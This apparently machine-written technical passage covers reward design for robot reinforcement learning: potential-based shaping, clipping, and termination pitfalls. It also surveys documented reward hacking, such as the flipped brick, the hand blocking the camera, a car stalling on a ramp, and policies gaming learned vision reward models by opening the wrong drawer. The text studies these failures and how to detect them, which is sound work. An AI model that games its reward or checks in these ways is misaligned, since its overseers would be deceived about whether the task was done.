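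Finishing can also be hard to learn once the arm has learned to hover, even if the bonus for finishing is large. Suppose the bonus is 100 from the start, so the reward correctly ranks prompt finishing above hovering, but the arm learns to hover before it learns to release the block. With 140 steps left, continuing to hover is worth about 68. An attempt to finish takes 20 steps, during which the arm receives only 0.5 per step for nearness. The total return is about 92 if the attempt succeeds, and about 61 if it fails and the arm goes back to hovering.

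Attempting the task has a higher expected return than hovering only if at least 23 percent of attempts succeed. A policy that succeeds 5 percent of the time has an expected return of about 62 from an attempt, so the updates will, on average, make attempts less likely. The reward ranks finished trajectories above hovering ones, but learning still fails because attempts return less on average than hovering until the arm is moderately good at the task.

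### Three causes of hovering

At least three different faults can make an arm hover for a whole rollout. They look the same on video, but the remedy for one may not fix another.

| Cause | Successes in the training data | Return of a success compared with hovering |
|---|---|---|
| The arm never finds success | None, or almost none | Higher, if someone computes it by hand |
| Success pays too little | Some early on, then fewer | Lower |
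| The learner credits the wrong actions | Some, but their number doesn't grow | Higher |

If the arm never completes the task, changing the size of the bonus makes no difference. The learner needs examples of success, which can come from demonstrations, starting positions close to the end of the task, or relabelled failures.

If the reward for success is too small, more exploration may do harm, because each additional success gives the learner better evidence that finishing the task lowers its return. Designers can find this fault before training with the arithmetic above, or later from a record of rewards and outcomes, for instance with an automatic warning when returns are high and successes are rare.

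Credit given to the wrong action is harder to notice. Suppose the angle of the arm's grip on the block at step 15 decides whether the block will fit into the bin at step 60. Over those 45 steps, the discount factor reduces a bonus to 64 percent of its size. PPO implementations commonly apply a further factor of about 0.95 per step when they estimate advantages, to reduce random variation. Together, the two factors leave the grip with about 6 percent of full credit for the success, while a wobble just before the release gets almost full credit. The learner can make up the difference only by learning to assign a high value to states with a good grip, which takes many successes.

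Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) address this fault in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*. They train a network to tell successful rollouts from unsuccessful ones, then reward the policy throughout the task for visiting the situations and taking the actions typical of success. A good grip then earns a reward at step 15. They prove that this reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and report much faster fine-tuning than with the sparse reward in simulation and on real robots. The method needs some successful rollouts to learn from, so it suits a policy that already succeeds occasionally.

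A robot can also dither near a goal without being rewarded for it. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) describes a simulated ant-like robot that had to reach a point in a maze. In one version, the predicted reward stayed high across most of the room that contained the goal. The robot wandered in and out of the room, doubled back near the goal and ran out of time. Its value estimate was nearly the same throughout the room, so it had no local signal showing where to stop. A version with sparser internal representations had a value estimate that rose steadily on the way in, and it reached the goal. This is one illustrative rollout, but it shows why an engineer should check the value estimate before blaming the reward function.

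### Paying for progress and charging for its loss

In the best-known early case of shaping gone wrong, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider first to balance and then to ride to a goal. Their shaping reward seemed reasonable, but the rider learned to ride in a loop and collect it repeatedly. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) describes the path as a circle around a goal.

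A loop can earn reward like this whenever moving closer to the goal is rewarded and moving away is not penalised. If each metre of approach is worth 1 point, a lap that takes the rider ten metres closer and then ten metres back earns 10 points, and the rider can repeat it until time runs out.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several such bugs to a common fault in the form of the shaping reward. Their remedy starts with a potential, written Φ(s), which gives every state s a score for how promising it is. The shaping term for moving from state s to state s′ is

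F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The arm earns a reward when it moves to a better state and pays when it moves to a worse one. To see what this does to the return, discount each term and add them up:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second step subtracts it. The second step adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. This cancellation, called telescoping, continues to the end, and over T steps it leaves only

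γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is bounded and the task goes on forever, the first of these terms shrinks to zero. The remaining term depends only on where the arm started, so shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return and can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other shaping reward of this kind is safe in every environment. Other forms may be safe in particular environments, but the designer has to show that they are.

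Suppose Φ is 0.9 near the bin in the hovering arm example. Staying there now yields 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 per step, compared with 0.9 under the old reward. If the arm starts far away, where Φ is zero, and the program sets Φ to zero again when the rollout ends, hovering returns exactly zero over the whole rollout. Finishing at step 60 for a bonus of 10 returns about 5.5. The same bonus was far too small before, but it is now large enough because the arm no longer gives up future reward by finishing. The final step of a successful rollout includes a term of −0.9, which cancels the earlier reward for getting near the bin, though it can look like a penalty for finishing.

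For the same reason, the bicycle agent no longer has an incentive to ride in circles. Parts of a lap may still earn a positive reward, as Bahrpeyma points out, but another full lap doesn't increase the agent's total.

### Raw progress differences on real robots

It is tempting to leave out the γ and simply pay for the increase in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). *Robo-Dopamine* shows why this can cause trouble. With discounting, the sum no longer cancels. It comes to

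−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × (Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …),

so every step the robot spends at high progress adds to its return. The robot has a reason to reach a good position and protect it.

The size of that incentive depends on how much reward a failed attempt loses. Suppose the arm has reached a progress of 0.9, and a failed release drops the block out of reach and returns progress to zero. Ignoring discounting, rewarding the raw change in progress gives 0.1 for a success, −0.9 for a failure and 0 for staying put, so the arm should attempt the release only if it succeeds more than 90 percent of the time. A separate reward of 1 for completion lowers this threshold to 45 percent. With potential-based shaping and a potential of zero at the end, the shaping term subtracts the same 0.9 whatever the arm does, so any chance of earning the completion reward makes an attempt worthwhile.

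Removing the policy-invariant shaping from *Robo-Dopamine* cut success on three real-world tasks from 85.0 to 41.3 percent. The robots learned to reach positions that were good enough and stopped there. A drop fits the theory, but its size is surprising, because at a progress of 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.99 the two reward formulas differ by only 0.009 per step. How the program handled the end of each rollout, or an interaction with errors in the progress estimate, may therefore have contributed too.

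*Robo-Dopamine* also guarantees only that potential-based shaping keeps the best policy the same as it would be under the completion reward alone. On real robots, the system awards that completion reward when its own progress estimate reaches 0.95. If the estimate reaches 0.95 on a near miss, the best policy may be to produce near misses, with or without shaping.

### Time limits and terminal states

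Real rollouts end, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't always vanish. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard condition for tasks that end, which is that the potential must be zero in every terminal state. An engineer who writes the potential by hand can meet this condition with one line of code. A trained network that estimates progress will not meet it by itself, and will probably give a finished task its highest score.

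Time limits cause the same problem less obviously. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that the last state a robot visits before the cut-off depends on its policy, so maximising the shaped return is not the same as maximising the original one. Suppose the block-and-bin program resets the potential to zero after a success but not after a time-out, and rollouts last 50 steps. An arm that hovers until the end keeps 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.9, or about 0.54, from the shaping. A completion reward of 1 on the last step is worth about 0.61. If a failed attempt leaves the block on the floor, where the potential is zero, a last-moment attempt beats hovering only if it succeeds more than about 89 percent of the time. With the 200-step limit and the bonus of 10, the same mistake hardly matters because it adds only 0.12 to the return from hovering.

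(Some training programs treat a time-out as an interruption and add the value estimate for what would have happened next. In that case the potential should stay as it is, because the value estimate continues the sum.)

Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode restores the guarantee, but *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that all trajectories that miss the goal then have the same return. An arm that nearly placed the block gets the same return over the whole rollout as one that never touched it, so the shaping can help only through the step-by-step estimates. The paper deliberately keeps the final potential, accepting a weaker guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

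In 2021, Mirchandani and colleagues tried adding limited shaping to sparse rewards. Their agents followed instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key" in a simulated grid world. An agent received a bonus, λ, when it completed a simpler instruction that seemed relevant, such as going to the red ball. It received the bonus at most once per rollout for each simple instruction, so it couldn't accumulate bonuses by going to the ball repeatedly.

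When a rollout succeeded, the program took the bonuses back on the final step N, subtracting

λγ^(t−N)

for each bonus paid at step t. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 at step 20 leads to a deduction of about 0.15 at step 60. The deduction is larger than the bonus because the return discounts it more heavily. After this "neutralisation", a successful rollout has exactly the return it would have had without shaping.

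Failed rollouts kept their bonuses. Taking those back as well would have preserved the best policy, but it would also have given every failure a return of zero and removed much of the help with exploration. To stop failure from paying better than success, Mirchandani and colleagues limited the size of the bonus:

λ < γᴴ r_H / n,

where H is the time limit, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last moment and n is the number of simple instructions. In one of their tasks, H was 128 and n was 36, and a last-moment success earned 2 on a scale where an immediate one earned 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit comes to about 0.015. They note that knowing more about the task, such as how long a good solution takes, justifies larger bonuses that may speed up learning.

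The bonuses helped most where random exploration got stuck. In one task the agent had to pick up a key of the right colour before it could open a door, and agents trained without bonuses rarely got past this point. A bonus for picking up keys solved this problem. The bonuses did not help on tasks that were barely harder than the simple instructions, and they helped only marginally on a set of more than 1.5 million compound instructions. Each comparison used three training runs. Recognising when an agent had completed a simple instruction took 15,000 positive and negative example pairs per instruction, which would be much harder to collect on a physical robot.

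### Potentials that change during training

Many recent systems revise the potential as they learn. This can be safe if each step uses the potential in force when the robot leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives at the next. Bahrpeyma gives the form, due to Devlin and Kudenko:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

The terms still cancel, because the score the robot receives on arriving in a state is the score it pays on leaving.

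Learners that store old experience and reuse it can easily break this pairing. Suppose a stored step shows the arm hovering at a potential of 0.9, and the progress model later revises its score for that position to 0.95. If the program updates only the arrival score, the step earns 0.99 × 0.95 − 0.9, or about +0.04, for standing still each time the learner reuses it. Updating both scores gives −0.0095 and avoids the error. But the learner then has a slightly different problem to solve after each revision, and the theory doesn't show how well it will do.

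Potentials that depend on more than the current physical state need similar caution. Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026), in *LLM-ALSO*, use a language model to adjust shaping for teams of simulated foraging agents. Their potential also depends on a memory of visited areas and failed attempts, and they explicitly do not claim the usual guarantee. They evaluate every policy on the original sparse reward alone, which is a sensible precaution even when the guarantee holds.

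Ordinary reward processing can also undo the cancellation. Some programs clip negative rewards to zero to make training more stable. An arm that rocks between potentials of 0.5 and 0.9 gains about 0.39 on each approach and should lose about 0.41 on each retreat. With clipping, it loses nothing on the retreat, so it can accumulate reward by repeating the motion, as the bicycle did with its loop.

### What potential-based shaping leaves to exploration

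A correctly built potential guarantees that the best policy stays the best, but not that the learner will find it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several standard algorithms, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates of each action's value already include the potential. The shaping therefore acts as an initial guess at those values, and how much it helps depends on how good that guess is.

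For the block-and-bin arm, a potential based on nearness helps the arm learn to carry the block to the bin. It doesn't help the arm learn to open the gripper if the potential is the same just before and just after the release. If the arm must first back away to clear the rim, the potential discourages that move. If the arm releases the block correctly in only one rollout out of 10,000, nine batches in ten will still contain no success, however carefully the designer sets the terminal potential.

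The practical evidence is mixed as well. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based version converged only marginally faster. However, its shaping terms were much more robust to changes in their scale, so they would need less weight tuning. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko improved deep reinforcement learning results by adding a constant to the potential, although in the idealised theory this changes every policy's return by the same amount and so should not affect which policy is best.

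## How policies exploit hand-written rewards in physical tasks

Potential-based shaping can remove the incentive to hover, but it doesn't ensure that a reward term measures the right thing. Small errors in hand-written terms have produced unintended behaviour. The evidence for these exploits ranges from hardware comparisons to single clips in a video.

### Raising a brick without lifting it

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Random movement almost never stacks two bricks, so they added rewards for intermediate stages. The arm earned 0.125 for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1.0 for stacking it. Their published reward counts the brick as grasped if it is at least 3 cm above the table, which they considered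 possible only if the arm is holding it.

While they were still designing these terms, the arm learned to flip the brick over because their program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. In the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) identify this point as the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face off the table, even though the gripper is holding nothing.

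Suppose the flipped brick earned 0.25 per step. Without discounting, a flip at step 20 would return 32.5 over the remaining 130 steps. Grasping and lifting the brick at step 20 would return the same, but the fingers have to close around it accurately. A flip may need only a shove, so random movement is likely to find it first. The learner settled on the flip, which was an easy way to earn part of the reward but not the best policy under this reward, since stacking the bricks by step 50 would return at least 100.

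A check that the gripper was holding the brick would have exposed the flip. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification that requires the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. The evidence is anecdotal, since Popov and colleagues mention the flip in one sentence and show it in a video but don't say how often it happened. They fixed the problem, and their final policies stacked the bricks from 95.5 percent of 1,000 random starts.

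Rewards that divide one quantity by another can be exploited in a similar way. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that trains legged robots, gives an example term for energy efficiency:

forward speed / (mechanical power + 0.01).

A robot that walks at 1 m/s and uses 100 watts earns about 0.01 per step. A robot that locks its joints and topples forward at 0.1 m/s uses no mechanical power, so it earns 10 per step. At fifty steps a second, half a second of toppling earns 250, while twenty seconds of walking earns 10. The documentation doesn't report any robot that learned to do this, and other terms in a complete reward might prevent it. Still, comparing the two trajectories on paper is enough to reject the term in this form.

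### A velocity reward that tolerates creeping

Designers usually reward walking robots for matching a commanded velocity. Bora used a common formula for this,

r = exp(−(c − v)² / σ²),

where c is the commanded velocity, v is the actual velocity and σ sets how much error the reward tolerates. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards zero as the error grows. When the command is to stand still, c is zero and the reward depends only on how fast the robot drifts.

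| Drift speed | Distance in 20 s | Reward, σ = 0.5 | Reward, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s | 1 m | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 m/s | 2 m | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 m/s | 4 m | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 m/s | 20 m | 0.02 | 0.0000001 |

Bora's simulated humanoid trained with σ = 0.5 and crept forward on every command to stand still. The reason is the shape of the curve near zero. Let g(v) be everything else in the return that depends on the drift speed. The total is then

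f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v).

The slope of the velocity reward is −(2v/σ²) exp(−v²/σ²), which is zero when v is zero, so the slope of the total at zero speed is g′(0). If stepping slightly forward is any easier than balancing on the spot, g′(0) is positive and the total rises as the robot starts to move. The velocity reward can't prevent this because, at low speeds, its loss grows only with the square of the speed, while the benefit of moving grows in proportion to the speed.

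This proves that the best speed isn't zero, but the drift could still be small. For small speeds, the best speed is roughly σ²g′(0)/2. If moving forward adds 0.4 to the reward per m/s, the robot should drift at about 0.05 m/s. A drift of 0.2 m/s would need an incentive more than three times as strong. Bora gives the reward at 0.2 m/s as an illustration and doesn't report how fast the uncorrected policy drifted. The result comes from a single training seed in simulation. A penalty proportional to speed, applied only when the command was zero, nearly eliminated the drift.

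Halving σ would cut the drift to about a quarter, but would also remove most of the guidance for a robot that is far from its commanded speed. With σ = 0.25, a robot that is off by 1 m/s gets almost no reward, and a small improvement barely changes that.

The wide version of this formula is common. LeggedGym-Ex's default configuration file, *legged_robot_config.py*, gives the reward as exp(−error²/sigma) with sigma set to 0.25. Because this formula doesn't square sigma, it produces the same curve as Bora's with σ = 0.5. *FT-WBC* (2026), on controlling a legged robot with an arm, also uses 0.25, but its printed formula squares σ, which gives the narrower curve. An engineer who copies the number without checking the formula could change how much reward the robot gets for creeping.

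The average reward can hide the drift further. By default, each new command in LeggedGym-Ex has a 0.4 probability of being a command to stand still. If the robot follows all other commands perfectly and drifts at 0.2 m/s when told to stand, its average velocity reward falls by only about 6 percent. Measuring how far the robot moves during a 20-second command to stand would make the fault obvious.

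The same kind of reward can also favour stopping. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that policies trained from scratch tended to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling. With σ = 0.5, a robot that should walk at 0.6 m/s still receives about 0.24 per step for standing still. If crossing the obstacle earns 1 per step and falling ends the rollout immediately, stopping has the higher expected return until the robot succeeds in more than 24 percent of its attempts. The paper added a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the command. A reward for getting past the obstacle wasn't an option because the robot could not track its own position.

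Bora's humanoid also held its waist at a joint limit when the reward had no term for the waist. The total reward did not reveal this fault either.

### When falling over costs less than walking

Most walking simulations end the rollout when the robot falls, which saves time and avoids collecting useless data. But if the reward is negative at every step, falling also stops the robot from accumulating more negative reward.

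Suppose an untrained robot earns 0.2 per step for following its velocity command, and loses 0.5 per step in penalties for torque, tilting and jerky motion. Violent movement costs more per step, but it makes the robot fall almost immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are:

| Behaviour | Reward per step | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy walking | −0.3 | 1,000 | −30.0 |
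| Thrashing until it falls | −1.0 | 10 | −9.6 |
| Skilled walking | +0.7 | 1,000 | +70.0 |

Skilled walking has by far the highest return of the three, but the untrained robot can't do it. Of the behaviours it can manage, thrashing has a higher return than clumsy walking, so the updates make early falls more likely. The rollouts then get shorter, and the robot gets less and less experience of staying upright. The penalty for falling would have to exceed about 22 for clumsy walking to have a higher return than thrashing.

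*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) showed that ending rollouts early created a false optimum when rewards could be negative, using an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller has to balance upright. The paper argues that earlier work had not emphasised this danger enough, even though many designers already added a bonus for every step the robot stays alive. However, a robot can collect that bonus by standing still.

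Learners can add to the problem by commonly assuming that no further reward follows a fall, which makes the future after a fall worth zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that this is neutral only if rewards average zero. If a robot expects to lose 0.3 per step indefinitely, its future is worth −30, so falling looks like a large improvement. The paper proposes assigning a deliberately low value to the state after termination and tests the method on a real robot learning a swinging motion.

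When a policy learns to fall early, the return rises towards zero while the rollouts become much shorter. An engineer who plotted only the return would see it improving. A forum user described this pattern in *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio*, a post about training a home-built robot dog in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab. The robot moved its legs so wildly that it touched the ground and triggered a reset almost immediately. This is one person's report, and a fault in the robot model could have caused the same behaviour.

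A policy can gain by falling early if continuing would earn negative reward. Some locomotion code prevents this by raising any negative reward total for a step to zero. LeggedGym-Ex does this by default, and its default penalty for falling is zero. Clumsy walking and thrashing then both return zero, so falling early has no advantage, and any step with a positive total improves the return.

When a step's total reward is clipped so that it can't fall below zero, penalties have no further effect once the total reaches zero. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.6 per step and can slam its foot down for a penalty of 40. Without clipping, the slam lowers that step's reward by 40. With clipping, it lowers it by only 0.6. If the slam helps the robot keep its speed and raises its reward to 0.9 for each of the next ten steps, the robot gains 3 over those steps, for a net gain of 2.4. Increasing the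 penalty from 40 to 4,000 would make no difference. An engineer can detect this by recording the total before clipping and the largest contact force in each rollout.

Clipping also removes information early in training, when the robot's total reward may be negative on most steps. A slightly bad movement and a very bad one then get the same reward.

A related problem affects methods that enforce limits by ending the rollout with some probability. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) analyses a method that multiplies each reward by 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of termination. This shrinks the penalties as well as the task reward. If the task reward is 1 and the penalties are 3, the total is −2 when δ is zero but only −0.2 when δ is 0.9. When the total is negative, breaking a limit therefore brings it closer to zero. The quantities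 that designers penalise, such as joint power, are physically linked to the ones they limit, so large penalties and broken limits tend to occur together.

The paper makes every reward term positive. Instead of a penalty proportional to joint power, ψ, the robot receives a reward of exp(−ψ/μ), where μ is a scaling constant. Unlike clipping, this still ranks mildly bad movements above very bad ones, although the curve becomes nearly flat when ψ is very large.

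Discounting can also make a robot delay its penalties. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewarded legged robots for being at a target when the rollout ended, and penalised effort throughout. Suppose the rollout lasts 300 steps, the walk takes 100 steps with a penalty of 0.01 each, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. The total discounted penalty is about 0.63 if the robot walks immediately, but only about 0.08 if it waits 200 steps first. The reward at the end is the same in both cases, so the robot does better by stalling. Training therefore needed a separate penalty for stalling.

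### Motion that works only in simulation

A policy can also earn a high return through an error in the simulated physics. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, where one task for a four-legged robot with an arm on its back was to throw a ball as far as possible. The arm's motors drive its joints through gears with lag and complicated friction, which a standard simulator does not reproduce well. Maximising throwing distance in simulation can therefore lead a policy to use motions that the real gears cannot deliver.

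For a controlled comparison, Fey and colleagues fixed the arm to a stationary base and trained throwing policies in six versions of the simulator. The policy from the unmodified simulator moved erratically on the real arm and failed to throw the ball. Policies trained with randomised motor properties were also unstable, even when the policy could estimate those properties as it moved. Two other corrections to the motor model produced throws that were promising in simulation but transferred less well to the real arm.

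The best results came from a neural network that adjusts the simulated torques so that the simulated joints move like the real ones. It learned from about 50 seconds of recordings for each motor and five minutes of random movement. The policy trained with this correction threw farthest on the real arm and had the smallest gap between simulated and real distances. In a later test with the whole robot, a policy trained with the same correction threw a 100-gram ball about 20 metres, slightly farther than in simulation.

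Fey and colleagues describe the unwanted behaviour as reward hacking, but a failure on hardware doesn't prove that the policy exploited the simulator. The policy may have been too fragile to work with unfamiliar motors. Running the failed policy in the corrected simulator would help distinguish these explanations. If the long throw also disappeared there, its distance must have depended on the faulty motor model.

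The correction also covered only the arm's motors. In another task, the robot learned to pull a sled, and in simulation it pulled loads of up to 150 kg. The real robot pulled a cart with 113 newtons of friction for ten metres, but moved one with 230 newtons only about half a metre. These results show that good transfer on throwing was not enough to establish how the robot would perform on a different task. They don't measure the gap between simulation and reality, because the mass of a simulated sled and the friction of a real cart aren't directly comparable.

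During development, the athletic movements also broke two of the arm's links and slightly bent a third. The team reinforced the arm and listed modelling structural strength as future work. A distance reward alone cannot discourage such damage, because a throw that would break the real arm still earns full reward in a simulation where the arm cannot break.

*KlaskTron* (2026) is a physical platform for training policies that compete against each other. Policies trained with idealised motors and randomised physics failed to transfer, but a motor model learned from 12.5 minutes of recordings worked on the first attempt without randomisation. Varying the parameters of a wrong model doesn't help if none of the variations behaves like the real motor.

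Policies can also exploit errors in simulated contact. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) penalises the absolute value of the mechanical work done by a robot's joints, so that the policy can't earn reward from inaccurate contact physics. Suppose the simulated ground pushes a leg too hard, and a joint resists with 10 newton-metres while turning backwards at 5 radians per second. Torque times speed is −50, so a penalty that kept the sign would add 50 to the reward, whereas the absolute value subtracts 50. The paper presents this as a precaution and doesn't report a policy that had exploited such errors.

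Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead exploited a bug in its simulator, hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. This example comes from a single video. They argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption about the world rather than the bug itself, and that such an assumption could also affect a robot outside simulation.

### Whether stronger learners exploit more

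Krakovna and colleagues also suggested that a better learning algorithm might find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this idea systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments: controlling cars in traffic, setting COVID-19 social-distancing rules, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. None involved a robot arm or a legged robot. The traffic environment, in which the policy sets the acceleration of some of the cars, is the closest to robotics.

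Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand depending on the environment. They also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations, each in a single environment. For five of the nine proxy rewards, greater capability lowered the policy's true reward. For four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly at some network size.

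One example is a car that has to merge onto a highway. The designers want short journeys, but they reward the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average because the many cars on the highway could keep their speed, but the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination. Recording each journey's duration would have revealed the problem.

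The results are less uniform than the highway example suggests. When policies had more precise actions or better observations, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks generally improved the real game score as well, though some agents instead exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. Some of the true rewards are also debatable. The larger pandemic policy kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scores worse only because the true reward includes the political cost of acting early.

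Checking whether the proxy and the true reward usually rise together would not have been a reliable safeguard. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 rollouts of each policy they checked, and reward hacking occurred even where the correlation was strongly positive. The correlation was lower after training than near the start, which makes sense because training had moved the policy towards behaviour where the two rewards disagree. It was negative only in the highway merge.

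They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. On a scale where 50 percent is chance, the detectors scored between 45 and 89 percent, and each fell below 60 percent on at least one task.

In later work, according to Bora's summary, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured scaling laws for over-optimising a proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) defined reward hacking in terms of the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under a starting policy. Neither result establishes how often larger networks produce sudden failures in robots, and none of the robot studies described here varied the learner's capability as Pan and colleagues did. It is still unwise to assume that a reward is safe because a small network learned acceptable behaviour from it. A team that switches to a larger network, trains for longer or adds a better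 sensor should repeat its outcome tests on the new policy.

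## Testing a learned visual reward before training on it

A hand-written reward needs measurements such as the height of a brick or the distance from a gripper to a bin. A simulator provides these exactly, but on a physical robot somebody has to obtain them, often with a camera and a fragile rule. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such rule, which detects when an object is in place by tracking coloured pixels in part of the image.

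A learned reward model replaces these measurements with a trained network that takes images from a rollout and an instruction, such as "put the block in the bin", and scores how well the robot did. A team can move to a new task by changing the instruction instead of writing new reward code. But the score is still a proxy, and a policy can raise it by making the images look right.

### The hand in front of the camera

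Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave an early example of learning rewards from human judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They asked people to compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and say which was better. They trained a network to learn a reward that explained the answers, trained a policy on that reward, and then had people compare clips of the new behaviour. According to OpenAI's 2017 article on the work, *Learning from human preferences*, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the same task by hand and got a less elegant flip.

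One robot in this work was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. A single image gives little information about depth, so a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand around it. The evaluators judged what they could see, the reward model learned their judgements, and the policy learned to produce the view that scored well. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

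OpenAI doesn't report how often the trick occurred, but the same weakness is easy to introduce by accident. If the only camera for the block-and-bin arm points straight down, a block held above the bin looks much like a block inside it.

### The case for learned rewards

Most recent reward models are vision-language models trained further on robot videos. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) make a good case for them in *ROBOREWARD*. They argue that reinforcement learning on physical robots has depended on people who label every rollout or on brittle reward functions that experts tune by trial and error. Both take too much work for a robot that has to learn many tasks.

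RoboReward-8B takes a video of a complete rollout and an instruction, and gives a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement satisfied). Its developers chose this scale after comparing reward types on three simulated tasks. Policies trained faster with a learned progress score than with a learned yes-or-no judgement, and a five-level score worked about as well as a continuous one.

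Large public collections of robot videos contain very few failures, so a model trained on them gets little practice at recognising failure. Lee and colleagues created failures from successful videos. They kept a video but changed its instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became an example of a robot failing to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Without these artificial failures, the average error of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.845 to 1.450 levels on the five-level scale.

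RoboReward-8B had the lowest average error (0.665) of 22 models on 2,831 rollouts whose scores people had checked. Lee and colleagues then used its rewards to train a physical arm on two tasks. For comparison, they also trained the arm with rewards from a general robotics model from Google and from a person who scored each rollout.

| Source of the reward | Success, moving a toy | Success, opening a drawer |
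|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 80 and 90 percent is two trials. Even so, the arm improved a lot without anyone scoring its practice, and a reward model can be useful without matching a person.

In their simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models led to better policies (correlation 0.83). This supports the usual way of deciding whether to trust a reward model, which is to check that it scores successful rollouts above failed ones and then that the success rate rises during training. Both checks can miss a kind of failure that is uncommon in the test data but scores well.

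### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around such a failure. A simulated arm faces a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open and receives the instruction "open the middle drawer". A rollout succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It is a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer doesn't reach that distance and the upper one opens more than 20 mm further. All remaining rollouts are classed as other failures, and in most of them the arm achieves very little. The program determines these outcomes from the simulator's physical state, which the reward models never receive.

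The policies are diffusion policies, networks that start from random noise and refine it in steps into a short sequence of actions. The main reward model comes from *Robometer* (2026), which develops general-purpose robot rewards by comparing trajectories. The model receives the instruction and eight frames from a rollout, and the reward is its estimated probability of success at the last frame. As a control, Luo and colleagues trained the same starting policy with the same algorithm and amount of practice, but rewarded it for how far the middle drawer had actually opened.

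The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of 512 test rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Actual drawer opening (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

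An engineer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that training with Robometer worked, but the resulting policy opened the wrong drawer almost as often as the right one. Wrong-object failures rose in all eight Robometer training runs, by 7.4 to 13.5 points. In the eight runs with the control reward, they changed by between −0.4 and +4.1 points.

These figures leave out some bad behaviour, because a rollout that opens both drawers counts as a success. The share of rollouts in which the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further, including those counted as successes, rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 points with the control. A specification that required the other drawers to stay where they were would have treated all of these rollouts as failures.

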